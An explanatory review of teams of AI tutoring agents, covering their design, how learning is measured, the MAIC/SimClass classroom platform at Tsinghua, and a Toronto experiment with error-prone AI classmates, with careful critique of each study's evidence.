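# Teams of AI agents as tutors: how they work, what students learn from them, and how reliable they are

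## What a team of AI tutoring agents is and how learning is measured

A team of AI tutoring agents is a computer tutor made up of several programs that each do a different part of the tutoring. One program may track what the student knows, another may choose between a hint and an explanation, a third may write the reply, and a fourth may check it for mistakes. Most of these programs run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to the text it receives. Some teams appear to the student as a single tutor, while others appear on the screen as a teacher and several classmates.

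### From hand-written rules to language models

Computer tutors are decades older than language models. The early ones, called intelligent tutoring systems, followed rules written by experts, who specified the steps of a correct solution, the errors students tend to make and the feedback for each error. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, cites a review of 50 studies which concluded that such systems can match human tutors. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) attributes their success to feedback on each step of the student's work, whereas simpler software marked only the final answer.

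Earlier tutoring systems took a lot of work to build. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that developers had to write all the subject knowledge and every feedback rule by hand, then repeat much of that work for each new subject. Students who asked about something outside the script got little help. A language model removes most of this work because a single set of instructions turns it into a tutor that can converse about almost any school subject, but it also tends to give students the answer.

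In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 203 students who worked with a chatbot in an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024 and 2025. The chatbot's only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers used a language model to sort 14,637 of its replies by how much of the task each one left to the student. Complete solutions made up 55.2% of the replies, explanations of the method 40.3%, and hints 0.3%. The sorting model mistook solutions for explanations far more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions is probably higher. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the tendency to give complete solutions has a more general cause.

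Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trace models' habit of giving answers to their training. Much of the text that models learn from has a question followed by its answer. Developers then reward individual replies for being immediately helpful, so a question that only helps the student five turns later isn't rewarded. The "dilemma" is an older term from research on learning for the problem of how to give students enough help to keep them from getting stuck without doing the work for them.

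Macina and colleagues also tried to train a tutor model not to give away answers. They rewarded it according to how well a simulated student (a language model playing a learner) solved a new problem afterwards, without access to what the tutor had said. Giving the answer no longer raised the reward, but the tutor still gave the solution in 61% of dialogues because doing so didn't lower the reward either. It gave the solution less often when the researchers added an explicit penalty. A designer might therefore prefer not to let the model that writes the reply decide how much to help.

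### Agents, teams and the path of one question

An agent is a language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools so that it can do one part of a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists four components of an agent: the model that does the reasoning, the actions it can take (such as searching or running code), a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. A team of agents, or multi-agent system, has two or more agents with different roles whose outputs the system combines or shows to the same learner. A model that rereads and corrects its own draft is one agent because everything happens in a single loop, but if a second copy of the model has its own instructions and corrects the first copy's drafts, the two copies are a team.

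Two other parts, the orchestrator and the learner model, matter as much as the agents. The orchestrator, which can be a language model or a few lines of ordinary code, controls which agent acts next and what reaches the learner. The learner model is the system's running estimate of what a student knows, gets wrong or needs next. It can be a probability for each skill, which a formula called Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) updates after every answer, or a broader profile. *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes profiles that also include misconceptions, motivation and preferences.

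Suppose a girl of eleven adds 1/2 and 1/3, gets 2/5, and asks the tutor whether that is right.

1. The orchestrator fetches her learner model. She adds fractions reliably when the denominators match and usually fails when they differ.
2. A planning agent takes her question and this record and chooses a teaching move. It could supply the answer, explain common denominators, or ask something that brings the error to light. It chooses to ask.
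3. A writing agent drafts the line: "You started with 1/2 and added something. Is 2/5 more than 1/2?"
4. A checking agent examines the draft before she sees it. The arithmetic holds (2/5 is less than 1/2, so her sum has shrunk), and the correct answer, 5/6, appears nowhere. With a fault in the draft, the orchestrator would send it back for another try.
5. The girl reads one line of text. Whatever she types next goes into the learner model, and the round starts again.

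Few real systems look exactly like this. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a tutor in which fixed rules, instead of a planning agent, pick the one agent that may act. In the system Chu and colleagues describe, one agent drafts comments on students' answers and a second removes excessive praise and unfounded guesses. In ITAS, a tutor for university science courses, three agents work at the same time on the lecture video, the student's code and a suitable hint, and a fourth merges what they produce. ITAS has no checking step like the one in Chu and colleagues' system.

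### Hidden teams, visible characters and human members

In ITAS, for example, the student talks with one tutor and need not know that there are four agents behind it. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) lists assessment, retrieval, planning and dialogue as the tasks that multi-agent designs usually divide among their agents.

In other systems the learner meets the agents as separate characters. Li and Zheng (2026) reviewed 52 studies in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* and found classrooms with a teacher agent, teaching assistants and classmates who join the discussion. The orchestrator in these classrooms must also decide whom to address, when to step in and when to let the classmates talk. Adak and colleagues want researchers to evaluate these classrooms separately from hidden teams. That seems right, because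 a hidden team is justified if its replies are better than one agent's, whereas an AI classmate has to help the student enough to justify the time and attention it takes up.

A team can also include a person. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial in which LearnLM, a tutoring system from Google, drafted replies and a human tutor reviewed them. Having a person rather than another language model do the checking agent's job is an advantage. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a guide from NSSA, a tutoring centre at Stanford University, compares the evidence for tutoring with different levels of human involvement. According to the guide, intensive human tutoring has strong research support, AI-assisted tutoring depends on how well a school carries it out, and fully automated tutoring has "significant evidence gaps".

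### Why split the work, and what it costs

Designers give several reasons for using a team. An agent with one narrow task needs shorter instructions, and a separate checker isn't biased by having written the draft. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) adds that several agents can bring different approaches to a problem and debate them, and can divide material too long for one agent to handle. The paper also describes the evidence that teams beat single agents as mixed and dependent on the task.

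Kim and colleagues found mixed results when they ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could examine news, filings and operations in parallel, the best team structure beat a single agent by 80.8%. On a planning game in which each step depended on the one before, the worst structure did 70% worse than a single agent. The average change across all combinations was −0.3%. None of the tasks was tutoring, but the fraction question above goes through a chain of dependent steps, which is the unfavourable case for teams. Gains also tended to disappear once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Models have improved a good deal since that study, so the case for using teams for accuracy alone has probably weakened.

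There is a mathematical reason for doubt too, which *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) sets out. Call the correct answer Y, everything a single agent has in front of it C, and the message that one agent in a team passes to the next M. The message comes from C, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than C did:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A planner's note that "she is shaky on unlike denominators" leaves out the girl's actual working. The result assumes that a single agent makes full use of C, but agents can get worse at this as a task gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a fresh agent starts without the accumulated clutter but loses information in the handoff, so splitting a task helps only beyond a certain length, if at all. By this reasoning, one fraction question is far too short to need a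 team, but a semester of one student's history might be long enough.

Both arguments, though, are about accuracy. In school mathematics, a modern AI tutor usually gets the right answer but has difficulty withholding it. A planning step outside the conversation may help the tutor keep to a hint when the student presses for the solution. This is a better argument for using teams in tutoring than accuracy is, but it needs its own evidence.

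Response time and cost are easier to measure. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, timed ITAS on about 100 real student questions. Each question triggers four calls to a language model. One specialist agent alone takes about 2.1 seconds. Waiting for the slowest of the three specialists adds 0.6 seconds and merging their outputs adds 1.3, so the team takes about 1.9 seconds longer than one agent would. On the cheapest service, the typical response time rose from 4.1 seconds with one user to 9.3 with forty, while on a priority service it stayed at or below 4 seconds throughout. The system is cheap to run, at 0.39 to 0.71 US cents per question, or under five dollars for a student who asks 675 questions in a semester.

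Errors that pass from agent to agent are harder to deal with. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that scoring only the final answer hides which agents made an error worse and which corrected it. Kim and colleagues estimate from logs of their runs that agents working separately with no check amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent reviewed the others' work. In the fraction example, if the learner model wrongly listed unlike denominators as mastered, the planner would treat the girl's error as a slip. The draft would follow the plan, and a checker that looks only at arithmetic would pass it.

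### Measuring what a student has learned

Performance is how well a student works with the tutor available, and a tutor often improves it. Learning is what the student can do later without the tutor, so it should be measured with an unassisted test, one taken without AI help. In the Turkish high-school trial discussed later, performance and learning moved in opposite directions. The gap was smaller in the university course that Lee and colleagues studied, where students could use the chatbot for assignments but not for the three exams. Assignment grades clustered near the top and did little to distinguish students, while exam scores varied. Knowing how directly the chatbot had helped a student barely improved predictions of exam scores, but 95% of replies fell into the two categories that gave the most help, which left little variation to analyze.

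A test right after the lesson measures what students still have fresh in memory, while a test weeks later measures what they have retained. Adak and colleagues also distinguish transfer, which is success on kinds of problems the student has not practised. A tutor's students can do well on the immediate test but poorly on the delayed and transfer tests.

The simplest score is the gain, the post-test result minus the pre-test result. A student who goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 points. Some researchers divide the gain by the largest gain the student could have made, here 60 points, which gives 0.5. Neither figure shows that the tutor caused the gain, since students also improve by taking the test twice, and those who choose to use a tutor may already be more motivated. Randomised trials address this by assigning people or classes to conditions by chance. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned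 students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor before they answered questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Among the 2,383 students in the analysis, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. Each AI tutor was a single model, so the result is not evidence about teams of agents.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of students' scores:

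effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) / SD

If a tutor has an effect of 0.2 SD on a test with an SD of 15 points, it added 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th. A short quiz on exactly what the tutor taught tends to give larger effects than a broad final exam, so 0.2 SD on the exam can be more impressive than a larger effect on the quiz.

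### Which evidence counts for most

Most claims about AI tutors rest on weaker evidence than an unassisted test. The cheapest evidence, and the weakest evidence of learning, is a rating by a model judge, a language model that grades a tutor's replies. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), which describes a contest between AI systems that make teaching videos, reports that the organisers rated teaching quality because they could not measure learning from every video. A model judge screened the entries, paid crowds compared those that passed, and experts ranked the finalists. The organisers justify this approach with research showing that observers' ratings of teaching predict achievement gains in classrooms, but that research does not show that a model's ratings do the same. Adak and colleagues report that model judges fail to match human labels on some aspects of teaching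 quality.

Researchers can also test a tutor on simulated students, which respond to the tutor and can be run by the thousands overnight. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how lifelike they are by having models supply the student's next line in real mathematics chats between middle-school students and human tutors. GPT-4.1, with simple instructions to behave like a student, made the same kind of move as the real student half the time. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 made the same error in about 2% of cases. Small models trained on real chats did so in 5 to 8%. Predicting one child's exact error is a severe test, but a tutor that does well with these simulated students has still been tested on few of the mistakes it will have to deal with.

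Engagement measures record what real students do, such as how long they stay, how much they write, and whether they act on what the tutor tells them. Some of this evidence is quite informative. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compares a model judge's ratings of feedback on programming work with whether students used the feedback in their next revision and whether they applied it correctly. But enjoyment and effort don't show that students have learned. Adak and colleagues cite Ruffle&Riley, a two-agent tutor that engaged students more than reading did but gave no significant advantage on a short-term test.

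The strongest evidence of learning comes from testing real learners without the tutors' help, especially in a randomised trial. The evidence is stronger still if the test comes well after the tutoring or asks learners to do something new. This ranking assumes the studies are done well, since a careless trial can be worse research than a careful study that uses an AI model as the judge. Evidence from real learners is scarce. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues audited, 10 measured learning in real people, and one of those tested transfer or delayed retention.

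## A classroom of AI agents at Tsinghua University

Hundreds of students at Tsinghua University in Beijing have taken courses on MAIC (Massive AI-empowered Course), a platform where the lecturer, the teaching assistant and the classmates are all AI agents. *From MOOC to MAIC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a successor to the massive open online course (MOOC). A MOOC shows the same recorded video to thousands of people, while MAIC gives each student a private class with several agents. The classroom design comes from SimClass, a research system that many of the same researchers built and tested in *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024).

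### From slides to a lesson

To prepare a MAIC course, an instructor first uploads lecture slides. In the first stage, which Yu and colleagues call Read, a model that handles both text and images (GPT-4V at the time) extracts the words and pictures from each slide and describes the page in writing. The system then arranges the slides' main ideas in a tree. In the second stage, Plan, a model writes the lecture script. Markers in the script trigger teaching actions, each with a type and content. For example, a ReadScript action contains the lines to read aloud, and an AskQuestion action contains a quiz question. The instructor has to check and correct everything the models produce, and can also give the teacher agent a voice, a teaching style and extra reading to use when answering questions.

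Yu and colleagues had three people rate each slide's script from 1 to 5 on tone, clarity, supportiveness and how well it matched the slide. MAIC's scripts averaged 4.00 and human lecturers' scripts 3.86. MAIC's average fell to 3.61 when the model wasn't given the slide images. Its narrow lead over the human scripts doesn't mean much, because human lecturers tend to digress from their slides, and even a useful digression would lower the score for matching the slide.

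In the course survey, students gave the AI instructor 4.12 out of 5 for communicating the goals of the course, but only 3.51 for feedback that helped them understand their own strengths and weaknesses. The lower score may be because every student hears the same script.

### How the system decides who speaks

In SimClass, the student shares a group chat with six agents. The teacher delivers the script and answers questions, and the assistant adds information and keeps the class on topic. The other four are classmates. The Class Clown jokes and helps a distracted student refocus, the Deep Thinker raises counterexamples, the Note Taker posts summaries, and the Inquisitive Mind asks about the lecture. In the main study, all six ran on the same language model, GLM-4, with different instructions.

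A lecture follows its script, but a group chat has no fixed order of turns. The orchestrator is therefore another language-model agent, hidden from the student, which Zhang and colleagues call the manager and later MAIC papers call the director. They write its task as a function:

L: Sₜ → (aₜ, fₜ)

Sₜ is the state of the class at time t, made up of the material covered, the conversation so far and the list of roles. The manager uses this state to pick an agent aₜ and an action fₜ. Only the teacher can read from the script or move to the next slide, but any agent can join the discussion. After each action, the system waits until the student writes something or a set time runs out, and then the manager makes its next choice.

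One exchange from the AI course shows how the loop works. The teacher has mentioned "vanishing and exploding gradients", and a student asks what they are and whether anything will really explode. The message ends the waiting period, and the manager picks the teacher to reply instead of continuing the script. The teacher explains that nothing explodes and that the words describe numerical problems in backpropagation. The student then asks what backpropagation is. The manager picks the teacher again, and the teacher explains that it is how a neural network adjusts its weights during training. The manager then picks the Note Taker, which posts a summary. If the student has no more questions, the manager can send the teacher back to the script.

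Unlike the fraction tutor in the previous section, this loop has no learner model, although Zhang and colleagues list knowledge tracing among possible additions. It also has no agent to check live replies. The instructor corrects the script in advance, but nobody can do that for answers to students' spontaneous questions.

Yu and colleagues tested 500 of the manager's real decisions by asking experienced teachers and teaching assistants what should have happened next. Its choices matched theirs more often when its instructions described each agent's role, but the researchers still considered its accuracy too low. A wrong choice often did little harm, since any of the agents could answer most questions. When one student said they wanted to eat steak, the Inquisitive Mind imagined a robot chef and led the class back to AI, but the assistant could presumably have done the same. If it matters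 so little which agent replies, the reason to have six must be what the extra characters do for the student.

### What students did in SimClass

Zhang and colleagues recruited more than 400 university students for two online courses and paid them for taking part. *Towards Artificial General Intelligence* has six chapters on AI and language models, and *How to Study at University* has seven on academic skills, stress and personal development. Only 118 students finished all the chapters, 77 in the AI course and 41 in the study-skills course.

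The researchers compared the classes with human ones using the Flanders system, an old method of classroom research that sorts each thing a teacher or student says into a category. GPT-4 did the sorting for ten students from each course. The teaching side did 82% of the talking in the AI course, close to the 77% in a published study of expert human teachers, but the style of teaching was very different. For every 100 times they lectured or gave directions, the expert teachers praised, asked questions or took up students' ideas about 150 times, compared with only about 6 times in the AI course.

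About 90% of student talk in the AI course in SimClass was unprompted, compared with 12% in classes taught by expert human teachers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that students felt free to speak. However, the count appears to include AI classmates, who are instructed to volunteer ideas and questions, so it is a poor guide to how readily the human students spoke up.

The researchers tested what the classmates contribute with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. Another 48 students took only the first chapter of a course, this time with GPT-4V as the model. One version had all the agents, a second had only the teacher and assistant, and a third was an uninterrupted lecture in which students couldn't write anything. Without classmates, the average student message in the AI course fell 26.5%, from 18.9 words to 13.9. In the study-skills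 course it fell a reported 45.2%, from 15.5 words to 8.2 (these rounded averages give 47%). Students also rated the version with classmates higher for helping them understand the material and for making the class feel social.

So the classmates probably got students to write more, at least in a first session. But if the 48 students were spread evenly over three versions and two courses, there were only eight in each group. The ablation also didn't measure learning. Students took a short test afterwards, but the researchers used it to discard data from anyone who scored below 50%, on the assumption that they hadn't paid attention. Students who wrote longer messages may have been thinking more, or they may just have been replying to the Class Clown. The controlled experiment in the next section is better evidence about learning because it tested what people could do after working with AI classmates.

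### Why talkative students score higher

The main SimClass study tested what students in the AI course knew with a quiz after each chapter and a final exam that drew on those quizzes. Students averaged 68% on the quizzes and 65% on the final, which suggests they retained what they had known at quiz time. There was no comparison group, so these scores can't show whether another kind of course would have taught them more.

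Students who sent more messages, and longer ones, also had higher quiz scores. The correlation with scores was about 0.33 for both number and length, so each accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Zhang and colleagues conclude that more interaction with the system leads to better learning, but the data don't establish this. A student who already knows some AI can ask better questions and will also do better on the quiz. A motivated student will both write more and study more. Understanding the lecture may also lead students to write more, since people who can't follow a lecture often have nothing to ask.

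Yu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by controlling for each student's score on the first module. The link between number of messages and average quiz score fell from 0.34 to 0.21. For the final exam it fell from 0.35 to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, although the link between message length and exam score remained. The first-module score is an imperfect measure of where students started, because they had already spent a module chatting with the agents before that test. Still, much of the original correlation seems to reflect differences between students who talk a lot and those who don't.

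Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Student engagement in collaborative learning with AI agents*, looked at the kinds of talk in more detail. They sorted 110 students who had completed the AI course into three groups, using their messages, personality questionnaires and a pre-test:

| Group | Students | Average messages | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active questioners | 63 | 31 | Two-thirds of messages were questions |
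| Responsive navigators | 33 | 27 | About half of messages were unrelated to the course content, including instructions to the agents and small talk |
| Silent listeners | 14 | 0 | Nothing |

After the researchers adjusted for pre-test scores, the three groups did not differ significantly on the final exam. The 14 students who wrote nothing are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and they all stayed to the end of the course, so they may have been unusually disciplined. Even so, they did about as well as the other students, which casts some doubt on the idea that students learn by talking to the agents.

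Interviews by Yu and colleagues also suggest that students tended to prefer MAIC's "continuous mode", in which the agents run the class from start to finish without student input. For students who choose this mode, MAIC is closer to an illustrated lecture with several voices than to a seminar. One student disliked having to respond after every sentence, and recalled speaking up once and getting no reaction from the AI.

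Hao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Student-AI Interaction Dynamics in Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, studied 305 students on MAIC and found that those with low prior knowledge gained more than those with high prior knowledge. They present this as a sign that the system can narrow gaps in performance. But a student who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, and the researchers raise the possibility of such a ceiling effect. Some students also score low on a pre-test because they had a bad day, and would improve next time whatever the teaching. To show that MAIC narrows the gap, researchers would have to find that the gap narrows more on MAIC than in an ordinary course.

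### An AI lecturer against a human and a video

The best evidence on learning from MAIC comes from a randomised trial. In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) assigned 140 undergraduates in Beijing to one of three ways of studying two modules of the AI course. One group attended a live lecture by a human teacher. Another watched recorded videos and could open a separate chatbot. The third used MAIC, where an AI lecturer presented the material and students could interrupt it with questions. All three groups got the same slides and script, and the AI lecturer spoke in a synthetic copy of the human teacher's voice.

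The main outcome was how much control students felt they had over their learning. The researchers also measured engagement, time spent, number of questions asked and scores on a multiple-choice test right after the lesson. They analysed 125 students after dropping 15 who had given nearly identical answers throughout the questionnaires. Students with the AI lecturer felt more in control than students in the other two groups. They also asked roughly five more questions than the human-taught group and seven more than the video group. Self-reported engagement did not differ significantly between the groups.

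On the test, the AI group beat the human-taught group by 12.8 percentage points, or about two questions out of the 16 that counted. The comparison with the video group is less clear because the paper's text and results table differ. Qin and colleagues write that the AI group beat the video group by 11.2 points, but in their table that figure is the video group's lead over the human-taught group. The table is probably right, since in their discussion they claim better test results only against the human teacher. In that case the AI group beat the video group by 1.6 points, about a quarter of one question.

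If the table is correct, students who watched a video did almost as well as students who could interrupt an AI lecturer, although they asked far fewer questions. Both groups worked at their own pace and finished about half an hour sooner than the human-taught group. Being able to pause and skip may explain most of the advantage over the live lecture, with conversation adding little. Students took the test immediately, and it covered moderately difficult material, so conversation might matter more for harder topics or for retention. The trial also doesn't show whether a team of agents helps, because one AI character gave the lecture and answered the questions, and the researchers describe no classmates.

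### Who drops out

MOOCs lose most of the people who sign up, and MAIC's designers hoped that a more responsive classroom would keep more of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, found that 76 of 186 students in the first semester of the AI course did not finish it, a dropout rate of 40.9%. Of these, 34 never completed a chapter. The paper cites dropout rates above 95% for MOOCs, but the rates are only loosely comparable because MOOCs are open to anyone, while MAIC's students came from a top university.

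The dropout rate also depends on which students are counted. Hao, Jiang and colleagues likewise report that 110 students completed the AI course, but they count all 312 who enrolled, which gives a dropout rate of 65%. If these are the same 110 students, as seems likely, the lower rate leaves out many who enrolled but never really began.

Students who finished more chapters tended to write more often and at greater length, while their gender, year and subject made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the chat records to predict who would leave. It was right in 95.4% of test cases, compared with 78% for GPT-4 given a few examples. But each student supplied several cases, so unless the researchers kept all of a student's cases on the same side of the split between training and testing, the small model may be less accurate with new students.

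The researchers then used the predictions to send at-risk students personal emails that recalled moments from their own classes. Logins rose from 14 in the three days before the emails to 25 in the three days after. Eight of the 17 students who logged in afterwards had received an email, and those eight had been away for 53 days on average, so the emails probably brought some of them back. But the researchers did not withhold emails from a random group of at-risk students for comparison, and logging in once does not mean a student will finish the course.

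### OpenMAIC and the figures for its use

The journal version of the MAIC paper, by Yu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026), still describes the work at Tsinghua as "preliminary experiments", with more than 500 students and 100,000 learning records. Tsinghua University reports more than 700 students in its own account of the project and says that an AI-taught group "slightly outperformed" a human-taught one in course tests. Wang and colleagues refer to more than 3,000 students on the deployed system. These counts are evidence that the platform works outside a laboratory and that people will use it, but they don't measure what students learned, since a learning record only captures something a student did.

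The participation figures need similar care. The chipmaker AMD (2026) is working with the Tsinghua team to run the software on its hardware. It says the journal paper reports on a two-month course that 319 students completed. According to AMD, 86.3% of them interacted with the agents, and students spent nearly 80% of class time asking questions or starting new ideas. The 80% can hardly be a share of class time, because the AI teachers did more than 80% of the talking in SimClass. It is more plausibly a share of the students' own messages.

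Anyone can now run OpenMAIC, the open-source version of the system. Its release history begins with version 0.1.0 on 26 March 2026. Version 0.2.0 added simulations, games and programming exercises in April, and a June update let users edit a lesson's outline. Version 0.3.0, released on 28 June under the permissive MIT licence, added an agent that helps edit the course. According to AMD, the software keeps the original two-part design, in which a strong model prepares the scripts and quizzes once, before class, and a director then chooses the speakers live. The live part can run on a local computer so that students' conversations stay there.

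OpenMAIC has spread the design faster than evidence about its effects has accumulated. In *Student Development Agent*, Tsinghua researchers Jiang and Zhang (2025) call the evidence on AI teaching tools, including MAIC, inconclusive. They want rigorous controlled trials before schools adopt such tools widely, though they also tried using simulated students on MAIC as a quicker first check. The open-source edition also changes who is responsible for accuracy. At Tsinghua, an instructor supplied the slides and corrected the script, and subject experts monitored what the AI instructors taught. OpenMAIC can build a classroom from any topic or document, so a learner can generate a whole course, including AI classmates, even if nobody involved knows the subject well enough to correct mistakes.

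## A tutor joined by AI classmates who make mistakes

AI classmates got students on MAIC to write longer messages, but the researchers didn't measure whether those students learned more. *Beyond the AI Tutor* (Kumar, Vincentius, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, measured learning with a test that people took without help after a mathematics lesson. Some had one AI tutor for the lesson, and others had the same tutor plus two AI classmates who make mistakes.

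### Bob, Alice and Charlie

The tutor, Bob, gives hints, clarifications and encouragement but doesn't supply solutions. Alice, one of the two classmates, understands the concepts but often makes arithmetic mistakes. Charlie, the other, calculates accurately but sometimes misunderstands the concept, so he applies a formula where it doesn't belong. All three run on GPT-5.2 with different instructions. The researchers chose these weaknesses because arithmetic and conceptual errors are the two most common kinds of student mistake in mathematics.

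One of the problems asks for the average speed of a round trip driven at 30 miles per hour one way and 50 the other. Charlie might average the two speeds and answer 40. Alice would know to divide total distance by total time. If each leg is 150 miles, the trip covers 300 miles in 5 + 3 hours, but she might add the hours incorrectly, get 9, and answer 33.3. The correct answer is 37.5. A learner who can explain what is wrong with both attempts has understood the problem.

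When only the classmates are present, one picked at random posts a solution, and the other points out the error and offers an alternative. When Bob is there too, he comments on everyone's answers and directs his follow-up questions to a classmate and the learner in turn. The learner can step in at any time. The researchers told people at the start what each classmate tended to get wrong, so this differs from a tutor that makes mistakes without warning.

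### The lesson and the test

Kumar and colleagues recruited 614 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person got two of five types of problem at the level of the SAT, a US college admission test. Everyone first answered each problem alone. The control group then went straight to the next problem without a lesson or feedback, while the others had a five-minute lesson in a chat window.

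After both problems, everyone played Tetris for a minute as a distraction. They then took a test with the same two types of problem, but with new numbers and no help. For example, the round trip was now at 40 and 60 miles per hour, so remembering 37.5 from the lesson would not help. Anyone who still averaged the speeds would answer 50 instead of 48.

| Support during the lesson | Correct answers on the unassisted test |
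|---|---|
| No agents | About 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | About 48% |
| Bob | About 59% |
| Bob, Alice and Charlie | About 65% |

The tutor made the biggest difference. People taught by Bob alone scored 17 points higher than people with no agents, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of it may come from the five extra minutes they spent on each problem, because the control group had no lesson.

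Comparing Bob alone with Bob and the classmates is fairer, since both groups had the same lesson time. The groups differed by 6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = .307). If the classmates had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time.

### How much a six-point lead is worth

The experiment was too small to settle the question. Kumar and colleagues had estimated that they needed about 600 valid participants to detect differences of 5 points, but only 315 of their 614 recruits passed the checks for attention and authenticity. They suspect that many of the others were bots. The statistical model they had committed to in advance also failed to converge on stable estimates, probably because each person gave only two right-or-wrong answers, so the reported p-value comes from a different analysis.

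A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 59% to 65%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.06² ≈ 1,020

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much right-or-wrong answers vary at each success rate, and 0.06 is the difference to detect. A common correction for small counts raises the result to just over 1,050. The experiment had about 79 people per condition with two answers each, or roughly 160 answers per condition. With so few answers, a real 6-point benefit would reach significance only about one time in five. The planned 600 people would still have given only about 300 answers per condition.

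By the same arithmetic, the data are consistent with anything from the classmates lowering scores by 5 points to raising them by 17. Among people without a tutor, those with classmates also scored 6 points higher (48% against 42%). Averaging the two comparisons uses all 315 people and narrows the range to between 2 points lower and 14 points higher. Both ranges are slightly too narrow, because answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

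The experiment gives good evidence that a tutor helped and weak evidence that the classmates added something. People with both a tutor and classmates had the highest average score, as Kumar and colleagues report, but this doesn't establish that a team of agents teaches better than a single tutor. Kumar and colleagues also caution against concluding that any particular team will reliably beat a single assistant.

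The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes, because it had no group whose classmates always got the answer right. The 6 points, if they are real, could come from the errors, from seeing more than one attempt at each problem, or from having company. The participants were paid online workers tested minutes after a very short lesson, so the result may not carry over to students in a course.

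Learners judged Alice's arithmetic slips more harshly than Charlie's conceptual errors. This is a little worrying, because a misunderstanding will spoil every problem of the same type, while a slip usually spoils one. Perhaps the slips are easier to see. Most people can tell that 5 + 3 isn't 9, but a wrong formula followed by neat calculation can look convincing to someone who doesn't know the right one. If so, learners need a tutor most when Charlie makes the mistake.

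### Two assistants for one essay

Kumar and colleagues also tested more than one agent on a task with no single right answer. They asked people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. One group had no AI. Another had a single assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which commented on the draft in no more than 50 words at a time. The third group had both models, with separate jobs. On the argumentative essay, for instance, one raised counterarguments while the other dealt with logic and evidence. Of 419 recruits, 247 produced two usable essays.

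Compared with people who wrote alone, people with one assistant scored 0.33 points higher on a five-point quality scale, and people with two scored 0.23 points higher. The difference between one assistant and two was not significant. GPT-5.2 graded the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample of 83. But GPT-5.2 was also one of the models giving advice, so it may have given higher scores to essays that followed advice like its own.

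To measure how similar different people's ideas were, the researchers had a model extract three to five main points from each essay, then computed how close the points were in meaning, on a scale where identical points score 1. The average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant is statistically significant but tiny.

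Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that two specialised assistants can preserve the diversity of ideas that a single assistant reduces, but the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = .065). The two-assistant setup also added a second model and divided the roles at the same time, so one model playing both roles might have done just as well.

People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and they found the help less useful. They were more confident about writing on their own, but the researchers didn't have them write another essay without AI, so the experiment can't show whether that confidence was justified.

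### Why someone else's mistake might teach

Teachers used wrong answers in lessons long before AI classmates existed. In an erroneous example, students see a worked solution that contains a mistake and have to find, explain or correct it. This can make them work out which step fails and why, while a correct solution is easy to follow without much thought. Students who share the misconception also see the errors it leads to. Barbieri (2023) writes that earlier research found a benefit from incorrect examples in mathematics but left the reasons unclear.

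Studying mistakes doesn't reliably help students learn. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a digest from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a review of 40 studies in which the effect depended on prompts, feedback, task difficulty and students' prior knowledge. Vorobeva, Douglas and Muldner found no improvement in learning when they added erroneous examples to a fraction tutor for undergraduates (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Correct examples are also a strong alternative. Learning and the Brain, a site about research on teaching, quotes a meta-analysis in which worked examples raised mathematics results by 0.48 SD on average, with correct examples "particularly beneficial".

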